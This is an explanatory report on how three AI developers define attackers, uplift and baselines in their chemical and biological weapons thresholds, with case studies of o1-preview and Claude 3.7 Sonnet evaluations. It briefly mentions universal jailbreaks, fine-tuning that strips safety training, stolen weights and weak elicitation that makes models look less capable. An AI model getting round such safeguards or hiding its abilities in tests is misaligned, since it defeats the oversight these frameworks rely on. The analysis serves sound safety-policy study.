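# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind redefined the attacker in their biological and chemical weapons thresholds

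## What a capability threshold says about the attacker

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out in advance which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, in May 2024. The current versions discussed here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each covers help in making biological and chemical weapons, along with other dangers such as AI systems that speed up AI research.

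The companies build these documents around capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards once reached. A weapons threshold also describes the person the model would help. OpenAI's lower threshold, for example, concerns help to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)". The actor definition is the part of a threshold that specifies whose abilities the model would have to increase. Uplift is the extra ability that person gains, and it can only be judged against a baseline, which is what the person is assumed to have without the model.

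### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical (the 2023 version also had Low and Medium). Before release, the company runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. The board may reverse it. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during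 development.

The scores leave much to judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) described GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026 to approved organisations only. The model got 78.3% of questions right on a test of biological-risk knowledge, a little under the indicative threshold of 80% for High. Because safety training can hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which came to 85.0%. With this adjustment the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it at High. The company was still using the old levels then, although The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

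A company can also apply safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, which is called precautionary activation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again says the company is "treating" three models as High, which could mean either that it found they had crossed the threshold or that it is taking a precaution.

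Google DeepMind's main thresholds are called critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL and assesses a model more closely when it reaches that threshold. If a model reaches the CCL, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind also considers what comparable public models can already do and how well their developers safeguard them, so the same test result could lead to stronger safeguards in one year than in another.

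Before February 2026, Anthropic tied its thresholds to fixed packages of safeguards. CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covered help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and CBRN-4 covered help to moderately resourced state programs. Anthropic first applied one of the packages, the deployment and security safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. Its 2026 system cards call the current thresholds CB-1, for non-novel chemical or biological weapons, which somebody has developed before, and CB-2, for novel ones, which would be newly designed or enhanced. For each threshold, Anthropic now gives its own plans and the argument for safety that it thinks any frontier developer should be able to make. It plans to keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones for CB-1, but it no longer lists controls for future levels, having found such lists "overly rigid".

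### Six variables

A weapons threshold has at least six variables: the actor's skill, the actor's money and staff, the kind of weapon (known or novel), the scale of harm, the amount of help, and the baseline. The companies do not all specify the same ones. The table shows each company's current thresholds for weaker attackers.

| Variable | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
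|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "a basic relevant technical background" | no skill level |
| Money and staff | "individuals or groups", no budget | no budget | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Weapon | non-novel chemical or biological | known chemical or biological | CBRN, with no split between known and novel |
| Harm | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "severe scale", no figure |
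| Help | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "uplift" that adds expected harm |
| Baseline | none in the threshold | tools available in 2021 | no generative AI |

A specialist with a doctorate and no money fits Google DeepMind's definition of the actor but not OpenAI's idea of a novice. A wealthy group of beginners may fit OpenAI's idea but not Google DeepMind's definition. OpenAI covers specialists separately under its Critical threshold, where the actor is "an expert" and the weapon "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". A model can also reach Critical without any skilled attacker being involved, if it could do the whole job without human intervention once connected to equipment. Anthropic's upper threshold is for a well-resourced team.

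The amount of help, or uplift, is the vaguest variable. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that every member's threshold described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers had to judge for themselves what those words meant. Two companies could test the same model and agree on every score but still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

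The choice of baseline can decide the result of an assessment. A new model may help a novice a great deal compared with the tools of 2021, but add almost nothing to what is public today, including rival chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum saw a risk that, with a moving baseline, each new model might look like a small step while the absolute danger kept growing. It also thought that a fixed year might prove too inflexible in the long run, and left the question open. Google DeepMind's baseline falls somewhere in between, since it excludes rival AI models but includes ordinary tools as they improve.

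A company that revises a threshold can change several of these variables at once. In May 2025, according to the wording the Frontier Model Forum collected, Google DeepMind's threshold covered models that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", with a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The current text refers to "low to medium resourced actors", "uplift in reference scenarios" and "additional expected harm at severe scale". The actor definition looks wider, which on its own should mean that more models reach the threshold. But the company also dropped "significantly", replaced the mass casualty event with a scale it does not quantify, and switched from ability to expected harm. That last change could mean that fewer models reach the threshold, because a model might make someone more able to carry out an attack without making an attack much more likely.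 The actor definition alone does not show whether the threshold became stricter, and even the full wording gives little indication.

In Anthropic's lower threshold, by contrast, the attacker stayed nearly the same while other terms changed. The attacker had a "basic STEM" background (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in May 2025 and has a "basic technical" one now. Anthropic narrowed the weapons from CBRN to chemical and biological and added the phrase about catastrophic damages. The older threshold also included a test that compared what attackers could do with the model against what they could do with "2023-level online resources", given funding and up to a year. The current threshold for non-novel weapons has no such comparison.

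### Many novices, few experts

Novices and experts are treated separately because a model would add something different in each case. A novice here has basic relevant technical training but no specialist experience. Very many people fit that description. Lack of knowledge stops the few among them who might want to do harm, and a chatbot supplies knowledge. That knowledge may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum cautioned that an attacker would still need laboratory access and materials, so it wanted the novice threshold to prompt further assessment or safeguards rather than be treated as proof of danger.

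Experts are few and already have much of the knowledge behind known weapons, so the worry is that a model might help them produce something worse. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of its 2025 text, makes a similar distinction. It says that High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and that Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In the framework itself, OpenAI associates High with more likely and more frequent terror attacks using known weapons, and Critical with a threat that could kill millions. The industry agreed less about experts than about low-skilled actors. In May 2025 the Forum reported full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for the low-skilled group.

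Which group matters more depends partly on the added expected deaths from each, calculated as the number of attempts times the increase in the chance of success times the deaths per success. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success without and with the model | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, lesser weapon | 1,000 | 0.01%, then 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 |
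| Expert teams, worse weapon | 10 | 1%, then 3% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Novices, worse weapon | 1,000 | 0.01%, then 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

In the first two rows, the model multiplies the novices' chances by ten and the experts' by only three, yet the experts account for more than 200 times as many added deaths. A company that looked only at relative uplift would worry about the wrong group. If the model could take novices all the way to the worse weapon, as in the third row, they would add 4.5 times as many deaths as the experts. The ranking depends on the assumptions, and a test of what a model knows does not measure how many people will try or how many would die.

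The averages also don't show how the deaths would be distributed. The 900 deaths correspond to roughly one extra successful attack, while the 200,000 correspond to an average of a fifth of an extra attack, so usually there would be no extra attack, but occasionally one would kill a million people. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case will therefore give experts more weight than the averages suggest.

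The table also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but easier access might increase it. If a second thousand novices joined in, the expected toll from the lesser weapon would rise from 100 to 2,000, an increase of 1,900 instead of 900. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" is the closest of the three wordings to this calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI describe what the model enables a person to do and leave the number of such people out of the threshold.

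### The misuser and the thief

So far, the attacker has been someone who misuses a model that a company has deployed. The frameworks also cover a thief who steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) and can then run a copy outside the company's control. The thief needs to be good at breaking into computer systems but doesn't need to know any biology. The companies define the two attackers separately. Google DeepMind has deployment mitigations for the misuser, such as monitoring and action against accounts, and security mitigations for the thief. OpenAI keeps its safeguards against malicious users separate from its security controls.

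Anthropic and Google DeepMind grade protection against theft on a scale from RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each for a more capable class of attacker. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as defence against a nation state that has made the developer a priority target.

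For a model at its CBRN threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. One reason it gives is that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This makes sense if whoever steals the model is also the one who misuses it, but a skilled thief could publish the weights, and then even the weakest attacker could have the model with its safeguards removed. Google DeepMind allows for this in the same passage, writing that a leak could be "highly damaging".

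Anthropic made a related argument in May 2025, when it took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that the danger behind CBRN-3 came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, than through theft. The argument works for a crowd of novices but less well for a well-funded team, because a group that can hire scientists can probably hire hackers too. For its upper threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights roughly to SL4.

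## The first definitions, September 2023 to 2024

The three companies published their first frameworks within eight months of one another and described the attacker in very different ways. Anthropic published first and wrote the least about who the attacker was.

### Anthropic: a comparison with search engines

Anthropic (2023) introduced its AI Safety Levels in version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September. The company modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. Claude 2 sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

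A model could reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help, or if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The increase could come from spreading capabilities to more people, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic measured the increase against the risk people already posed using resources such as search engines and textbooks.

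This test did not specify the attacker's training, so a model could meet it by helping a student or a professor. But in the next sentence, Anthropic wrote that AI systems "would first elevate this risk from use by non-state attackers". A footnote defined these as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. It excluded governments and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, all of which Anthropic planned to consider at higher levels.

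Version 1.0 defined its threshold by comparison with a baseline. It named an actor only in a forecast about who would benefit first, and it identified that actor by affiliation, not skill. The footnote strengthens the forecast slightly by postponing the question of help to states. A model that helped only a state program would meet the literal wording of the ASL-3 test, but Anthropic seems to have meant to deal with such a model later. Anthropic's announcement the same day leaves this unclear, because it gave "terrorists or state actors" as examples of people who might use a model to create bioweapons.

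Anthropic acknowledged in an appendix that its definition of the actor was unfinished. For each type of weapon, it planned to identify the threats, then the model abilities that would worsen them, then tests to detect those abilities. The first step included defining "which actors, with what goals" might attempt what kind of attack. Anthropic had started with biology, where it was consulting outside experts, and reported "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem. It would probably have used the tests to account for attackers' skill. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, the company thought it might run controlled experiments on people with "similar levels of expertise to real threat actors", some with the model and some without.

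Anthropic defined the baseline much more precisely. It excluded other companies' language models so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and said this was a way to avoid a "race to the bottom". A model could still drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find by other means. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, pointed out that Anthropic sometimes defined risk relative to the world without AI instead of in absolute terms.

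Even a model that refused dangerous requests counted as ASL-3 if it could carry them out after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. That is enough to remove most safety training, which someone who stole the model might do. Anthropic would have to protect an ASL-3 model well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it, and could deploy the model only after it had passed red-teaming by leading experts.

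### OpenAI: experts and beginners in the same level

OpenAI (2023) published its *Preparedness Framework* as a beta version on 18 December. It set out four levels of CBRN risk and gave a reason for each, though it called its estimates of the upper three levels "speculative". Where a level contains more than one condition, the table gives each its own row.

| Level | Whom the model helps | Kind of threat | OpenAI's reason |
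|---|---|---|---|
| Low | no particular actor | CBRN threats in general, with information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | little change from the status quo |
| Medium | "existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" | known | experts learn faster, but they already have "significant domain expertise and reputation" |
| High, first condition | an expert | novel | a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, and defences against new threats are much weaker or missing |
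| High, second condition | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | any CBRN threat | "a major increase in accessibility" |
| Critical, first condition | an expert | highly dangerous and novel | it could cause millions of deaths |
| Critical, second condition | anyone | known | accessibility could increase no further |
| Critical, third condition | no human needed, once the model has tools and equipment | regulated or novel | it would allow attacks on an unprecedented scale |

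OpenAI joined the conditions within each level with "or", so a model reached High if it met either the condition about experts or the one about people with basic training. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course, which is less training than the science degree in Anthropic's current definition.

The scale combines two progressions. For known threats, the person who needs help becomes less skilled at each level, from an expert at Medium to anyone at Critical. For experts, the weapon becomes more dangerous at each level. By putting both on one scale, OpenAI implied that helping a first-year biology student create a CBRN threat is about as serious as helping an expert develop a weak new one. It gave a reason for each half of High but did not explain why it treated the two as equally serious.

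The public also could not have told from a High rating which of the two dangers OpenAI had found, although the two may call for different safeguards. OpenAI suggested that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, which would do a lot to stop large numbers of beginners but less to stop an expert with good credentials and bad intentions.

OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigation. It would release only models that scored Medium or below after mitigation, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below. If a model reached High before mitigation, OpenAI also had to strengthen security against theft. A Medium score brought no new obligation. OpenAI could therefore release a model that greatly helped experts make known weapons, but if the model gave beginners the same help, OpenAI had to add safeguards first. OpenAI removed the Medium level in 2025.

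### Google DeepMind: a separate threshold for each

Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May, with two critical capability levels for biology. The first, "Bio amateur enablement level 1", applied to a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" that could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". The second, "Bio expert enablement level 1", applied to a model that could give an expert, meaning someone with at least a PhD, significant help in developing novel biological threats that might lead to a high-severity incident.

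The company gave a separate reason for each threshold. It wrote that non-experts could not use many known biological threats because they did not know how harmful the threats could be or how to obtain and misuse them. A language model that filled those gaps could increase "society's vulnerability to fatal attacks by malicious amateurs". For the second threshold, which covered experts, it wrote that very few biological agents can cause harm of exceptional magnitude, and that finding ways to enhance them, or finding others as harmful, could raise the chance of "a very severe bio attack or accident". Because an accident needs no malicious person, this threshold could also cover an expert with good intentions.

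Google DeepMind set separate levels for helping non-experts and helping experts, whereas OpenAI had made them alternative ways to reach the same level, so readers could tell from the name of a Google DeepMind level which kind of help a model could give. Google DeepMind also had no equivalent of OpenAI's Medium level. A model that only helped experts reproduce known threats would reach neither of Google DeepMind's biological levels.

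Google DeepMind did not define "non-expert", so the line between the two groups was less clear than the reference to a doctorate suggests. A technician with ten years in a virology laboratory but no doctorate would presumably count as a non-expert, despite being able to do many things that a beginner can't. The baseline was also vague, because "other means" could include or exclude rival AI models.

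The thresholds covered only biology. Google DeepMind already tested its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and it listed these as candidates for a later version. It described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but had not yet decided which would apply to each threshold. If a model came close to a threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests. It removed the expert threshold in 2025.

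### The ratings of 2024

Google DeepMind's two biological levels were unlikely to affect anything in 2024, because the company planned to have the framework working only by early 2025. The framework document contains no rating of a Gemini model, and there seems to be no public rating of a 2024 model against either level.

Anthropic's models that year stayed at ASL-2. Claude 3 triggered none of the company's hard CBRN tests, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, though Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. A reader pointed out that triggering one would have required Anthropic to build harder tests, not to apply ASL-3.

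In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that version 1.0 required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. But weak techniques tend to make a model look less capable than it is, so a finding from such tests that a model is below a threshold warrants some caution.

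Of the three companies, only OpenAI changed its ratings in a way that involved the actor definition. It had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN. In September 2024 it released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of that month rated both Medium. The Safety Advisory Group kept the rating at Medium even after mitigation, "to err on the side of caution".

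In the system card for the full o1 model, published on 5 December, OpenAI (2024) based the rating on the model's ability to help experts with "the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". OpenAI considered the risk limited, for the reason given in its framework, but said the ability might be an early sign of later developments. It did not think o1 would enable non-experts to make a biological threat, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported the same reasoning about the September models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* records that the next model, o3-mini, also got Medium for CBRN.

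The claim about experts had decent evidence behind it. Six biologists used o1 for a week to answer long questions about biological threats. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, though it sometimes gave them incorrect details. In another test, 46 biology experts compared answers that human experts had written using the internet with answers from a version of o1 without safety training. They preferred the model's answer for accuracy 75% of the time.

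OpenAI also checked whether o1 might reach High through the expert condition. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tried to use the model to design new chemical and biological threats in 34 scenarios. They rated 22 scenarios Medium and 12 Low, and found that o1 gave no significant help beyond existing resources. OpenAI rated o1 Low, rather than Medium, for radiological and nuclear weapons after mitigation. It cautioned that it had used no classified information, which limited what it could test.

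Although the framework required no new safeguards at Medium, OpenAI added some, citing the recent rise to Medium as a reason. It filtered more sensitive CBRN material out of the training data and wrote new rules for when the model should refuse. It also stepped up monitoring and suspensions of users who misused its models. OpenAI described these measures as preparation for models that would reach High.

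### Could o1-preview help a novice?

In October 2024, Planned Obsolescence published the most detailed criticism of the September rating. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people interested in AI risk write. It argued that OpenAI's tests could not rule out a High rating for o1-preview, though it did not claim that the model was High.

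OpenAI argued that o1-preview could not replace laboratory skill. It was developing a test in a real laboratory with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before that test was complete, relying in the meantime on three multiple-choice tests. The author argued that a multiple-choice test can rule out help to a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it.

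The table gives the scores from September and the expert scores that OpenAI added in the December system card.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts, as known in October 2024 | Experts in the December card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 74.5%, and 81% for the final version | about 79%, with internet access | median 42% and consensus 57%, on a harder version without multiple choice |
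| Tacit knowledge: details that people usually learn only through experience | 69.1% | no score published | median 57% and consensus 80% |
| Cloning Scenarios: working out the results of multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% | about 60%, with specialist software | OpenAI no longer listed the test |

o1-preview did about as well as experts on ProtocolQA, so it did not fail that test. OpenAI gave no expert score for tacit knowledge, so outsiders could not tell whether the model fell short there. It was clearly behind the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, where it scored about halfway between them and random guessing (20%). That test has 41 questions, so the score could be off by roughly 15 points, but the gap to the experts is larger than that.

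The author had doubts about Cloning Scenarios for other reasons. FutureHouse, the research organisation that made both it and ProtocolQA, designed it to find out whether models could help professional biologists. Its questions may be harder than anything an attacker would face, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice. The experts also had DNA software and could break the problem into steps, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without tools.

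Some of the evidence about tools did not support the critique. The author reported that the US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview access to DNA software in a pilot study and found "no clear effect" on this test. The author still thought a better set-up might exist, since learning to get the most out of a model can take months. A novice working with a model might also do better than either would alone. In OpenAI's earlier results, for example, GPT-4o had seemed to raise novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%.

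The author wrote the post in a personal capacity but worked for Open Philanthropy, which had funded both FutureHouse tests. The author also praised OpenAI for publishing enough for an outsider to check, and said that other companies published much less.

OpenAI did not reply in the discussion on LessWrong, where the post was titled *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. The most useful response came from the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of mistakes in laboratory protocols, who pointed out that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could have very different scores on BioLP-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. If two tests of supposedly the same skill give such different results, at least one may be measuring something else. The author answered that o1-preview and human experts had both scored about twice as high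 on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, which suggested only that BioLP-bench was harder. The commenter agreed that those results looked consistent, but doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, since BioLP-bench had used graduate students and ProtocolQA had used PhD-level scientists.

The December card is the closest OpenAI came to answering the critique. It filled several of the gaps the author had identified, although nothing in it indicates that the critique was the reason. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience take the harder, open-ended ProtocolQA, and every model scored below the median scientist. This is better evidence for OpenAI's position than anything in the September results. But on BioLP-bench, o1-preview scored 36%, against a published expert average of 38.4%, which is not a clear failure. On tacit knowledge, where the author had suspected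 that the model might already match experts, every model beat the median expert, though none reached the consensus score.

The December results may also not describe the product people used very well. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that the tests in the card were largely not run on the full o1, and reported that OpenAI gave no substantive answer to questions about this over two days. OpenAI did state in the card that it had tested a "near-final" version.

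The critique's main point holds up well. OpenAI itself wrote in December that its tests were "a lower bound for potential risks", because better prompting, further training or longer use might bring out more ability. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Comparing the model with experts was also wrong for this threshold, because High was about what a beginner could do with the model's help, and a model that is worse than a scientist can still be much better than a beginner's own judgement. A fair test would have compared beginners with and without the model. OpenAI's 2024 study of human participants did this for written answers, with an earlier model, but not for laboratory work.

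OpenAI's conclusion may still have been right. Picking the correct answer about a failed experiment is very different from teaching someone to carry out an experiment, so high scores on these tests don't show that o1-preview had reached High either. The framework also required the model to enable a person with basic training to create the threat, so giving that person some help was not enough.

The beta framework had no rule for cases like this, where the test results were inconclusive. OpenAI chose the lower rating in September 2024, but chose the higher one when it faced similar uncertainty over ChatGPT agent the following year.

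## Anthropic names science graduates, then state programs, October 2024 to March 2025

Anthropic replaced its first framework with version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 15 October 2024. The new version specified the attacker's training, which the first had not. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background.

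### A science graduate with money and a year

In an appendix, Anthropic added that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but "no initial specialized expertise", which excludes a trained virologist. It did not say how much funding, so a rich group of beginners counts. The company chose the online resources of 2023 as its baseline to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating, though it admitted the comparison is hard to make in practice.

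The main text and the appendix word the threshold slightly differently. In the main text, the model must help people create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them. The appendix refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so a model that helped with only one of these steps could reach the threshold. Anthropic described the main text as a summary of the appendix, which suggests that the appendix should take precedence, but the company later used both. It repeated the main text's version when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and quoted the appendix when it first activated ASL-3 that May. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has a third version, in which the model can "meaningfully assist someone" with a basic technical background.

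The new threshold was narrower than the old one because it counted only help to people without specialist training. A model that helped a professor design a new weapon could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. The new threshold was wider in another respect, because it covered any CBRN weapon and no longer required catastrophic harm.

Anthropic did not say how much help was "significant", and wrote in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

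Version 2.0 also required Anthropic's staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after improvements that a "moderately resourced group" could make, such as further training or better prompting. Staff had to assume that attackers might get around the model's safeguards or steal it. The attacker in this policy is thus a beginner at making weapons but not necessarily at using AI. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It foresaw that it might do this for a "substantial period" with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

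To prevent misuse of a model that crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned four layers of protection: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

### Reasons in the policy and in the change log

Anthropic gave its reason for the safeguards in the body of the policy, next to the threshold. It wrote that a model with this capability could put such weapons within reach of far more people, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

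Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing the risk, partly because defenders might be able to use the same capabilities. It evidently did not expect that kind of balance between attackers and defenders with CBRN weapons.

The argument from numbers supports the choice of science graduates, since there are many of them. But Anthropic gave it as a reason for requiring ASL-3, and never explained why it had left specialists out. The policy also lists what informed the choice of capabilities to prioritise, including commissioned research, expert forecasts and conversations with other companies, but nothing on the list is specific to the type of attacker.

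In the change log entry for version 2.0, Anthropic mentioned "new capability thresholds" in general and then described eleven changes. It explained why it had downgraded its old threshold for models that can copy themselves and why it had added one for models that speed up AI research. The entry does not mention that Anthropic had redefined the weapons attacker as someone with a basic technical background. The only item about types of attacker concerns which thieves the ASL-3 security measures have to stop. Anthropic gave no reason for the choice in its announcement either.

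### How close Claude 3.7 Sonnet came

All of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2 when version 2.0 took effect and still were at the end of March 2025. The most difficult decision in that period was about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the first results were complicated enough that the testing team and the team reviewing its work went through several rounds of criticism before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on ASL-2.

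In the test closest to the wording of the threshold, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Anthropic ran the exercise with its own employees and outside participants from Sepal, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table gives the results of this test and the others that had a set mark.

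| Test | Anthropic's mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, average score with the model | 80% indicates ASL-3; below 50% suggests several key steps are wrong | 50% (Sepal) and 57% (employees) |
| Planning exercise, score with the model divided by score without it | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more means significant additional risk | about 2.1 |
| Long virology tasks that the model does itself | below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% |
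| 33 questions about biological weapons | better than experts on at least 27 | better on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | consistent expert level in every subfield | above the human baseline |
| Four sets of multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills | at or above human level on all four | no longer valid for ruling ASL-3 out |

Only the ratio in the planning exercise and the 33 questions clearly supported staying at ASL-2. The virology tasks were inconclusive, and Anthropic had stopped relying on the laboratory questions, which included ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, both of which OpenAI had used for o1-preview. Deloitte's experts also questioned the model over three days and found errors that would have prevented success in practice.

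The planning exercise was a better test of the actor definition than anything OpenAI had published for o1-preview, because it compared people with and without the model. But its upper mark, a score 5 times as high with the model, made little sense because no result could have reached it. Participants without the model averaged 24% and 27%, so even perfect scores with it would have been only about 4.2 and 3.7 times as high. The lower mark, which Anthropic needed to rule out ASL-3, could be reached with averages of roughly 67% and 76%.

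Twelve hours of writing is also far less than the funded year in the threshold. A longer trial might have given people time to correct their mistakes with the model's help. But as Anthropic noted, a written exercise leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, which could make a real attempt much harder. The company ran the trials with an earlier version of the model and checked that the final version scored similarly on automated tests.

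The threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own for these. It relied on the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks. On biology, it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and how well gains in a test translate to the real world.

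Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, noting that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, even with the model's help. But it also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, and it sped up work on classifiers and monitoring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two judgements are compatible because, under the policy, Anthropic was assessing whether this particular model could reach the threshold with some improvement, and a new model could be a much larger advance. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of its CBRN tests, and released it under ASL-3.

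One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* found the policy "extremely vague" and was confused that the company had not put such marks in it. Anthropic had in effect answered this in the log for version 2.0, where it wrote that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a fair practical point, but it means the company could change what counted as significant help to a science graduate from one model to the next without changing the policy.

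### Version 2.1: state programs with expert teams

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic named the existing threshold CBRN-3, kept its wording, and added a second threshold, CBRN-4. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic gave three examples of such help: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. The words "such as" before the list suggest that other kinds of help could count.

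In the appendix, Anthropic provisionally defined the threshold more concretely, as helping a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition covers only the biological part of CBRN. It is also a high threshold, since a model that brought such a team only halfway to that level would presumably not meet it.

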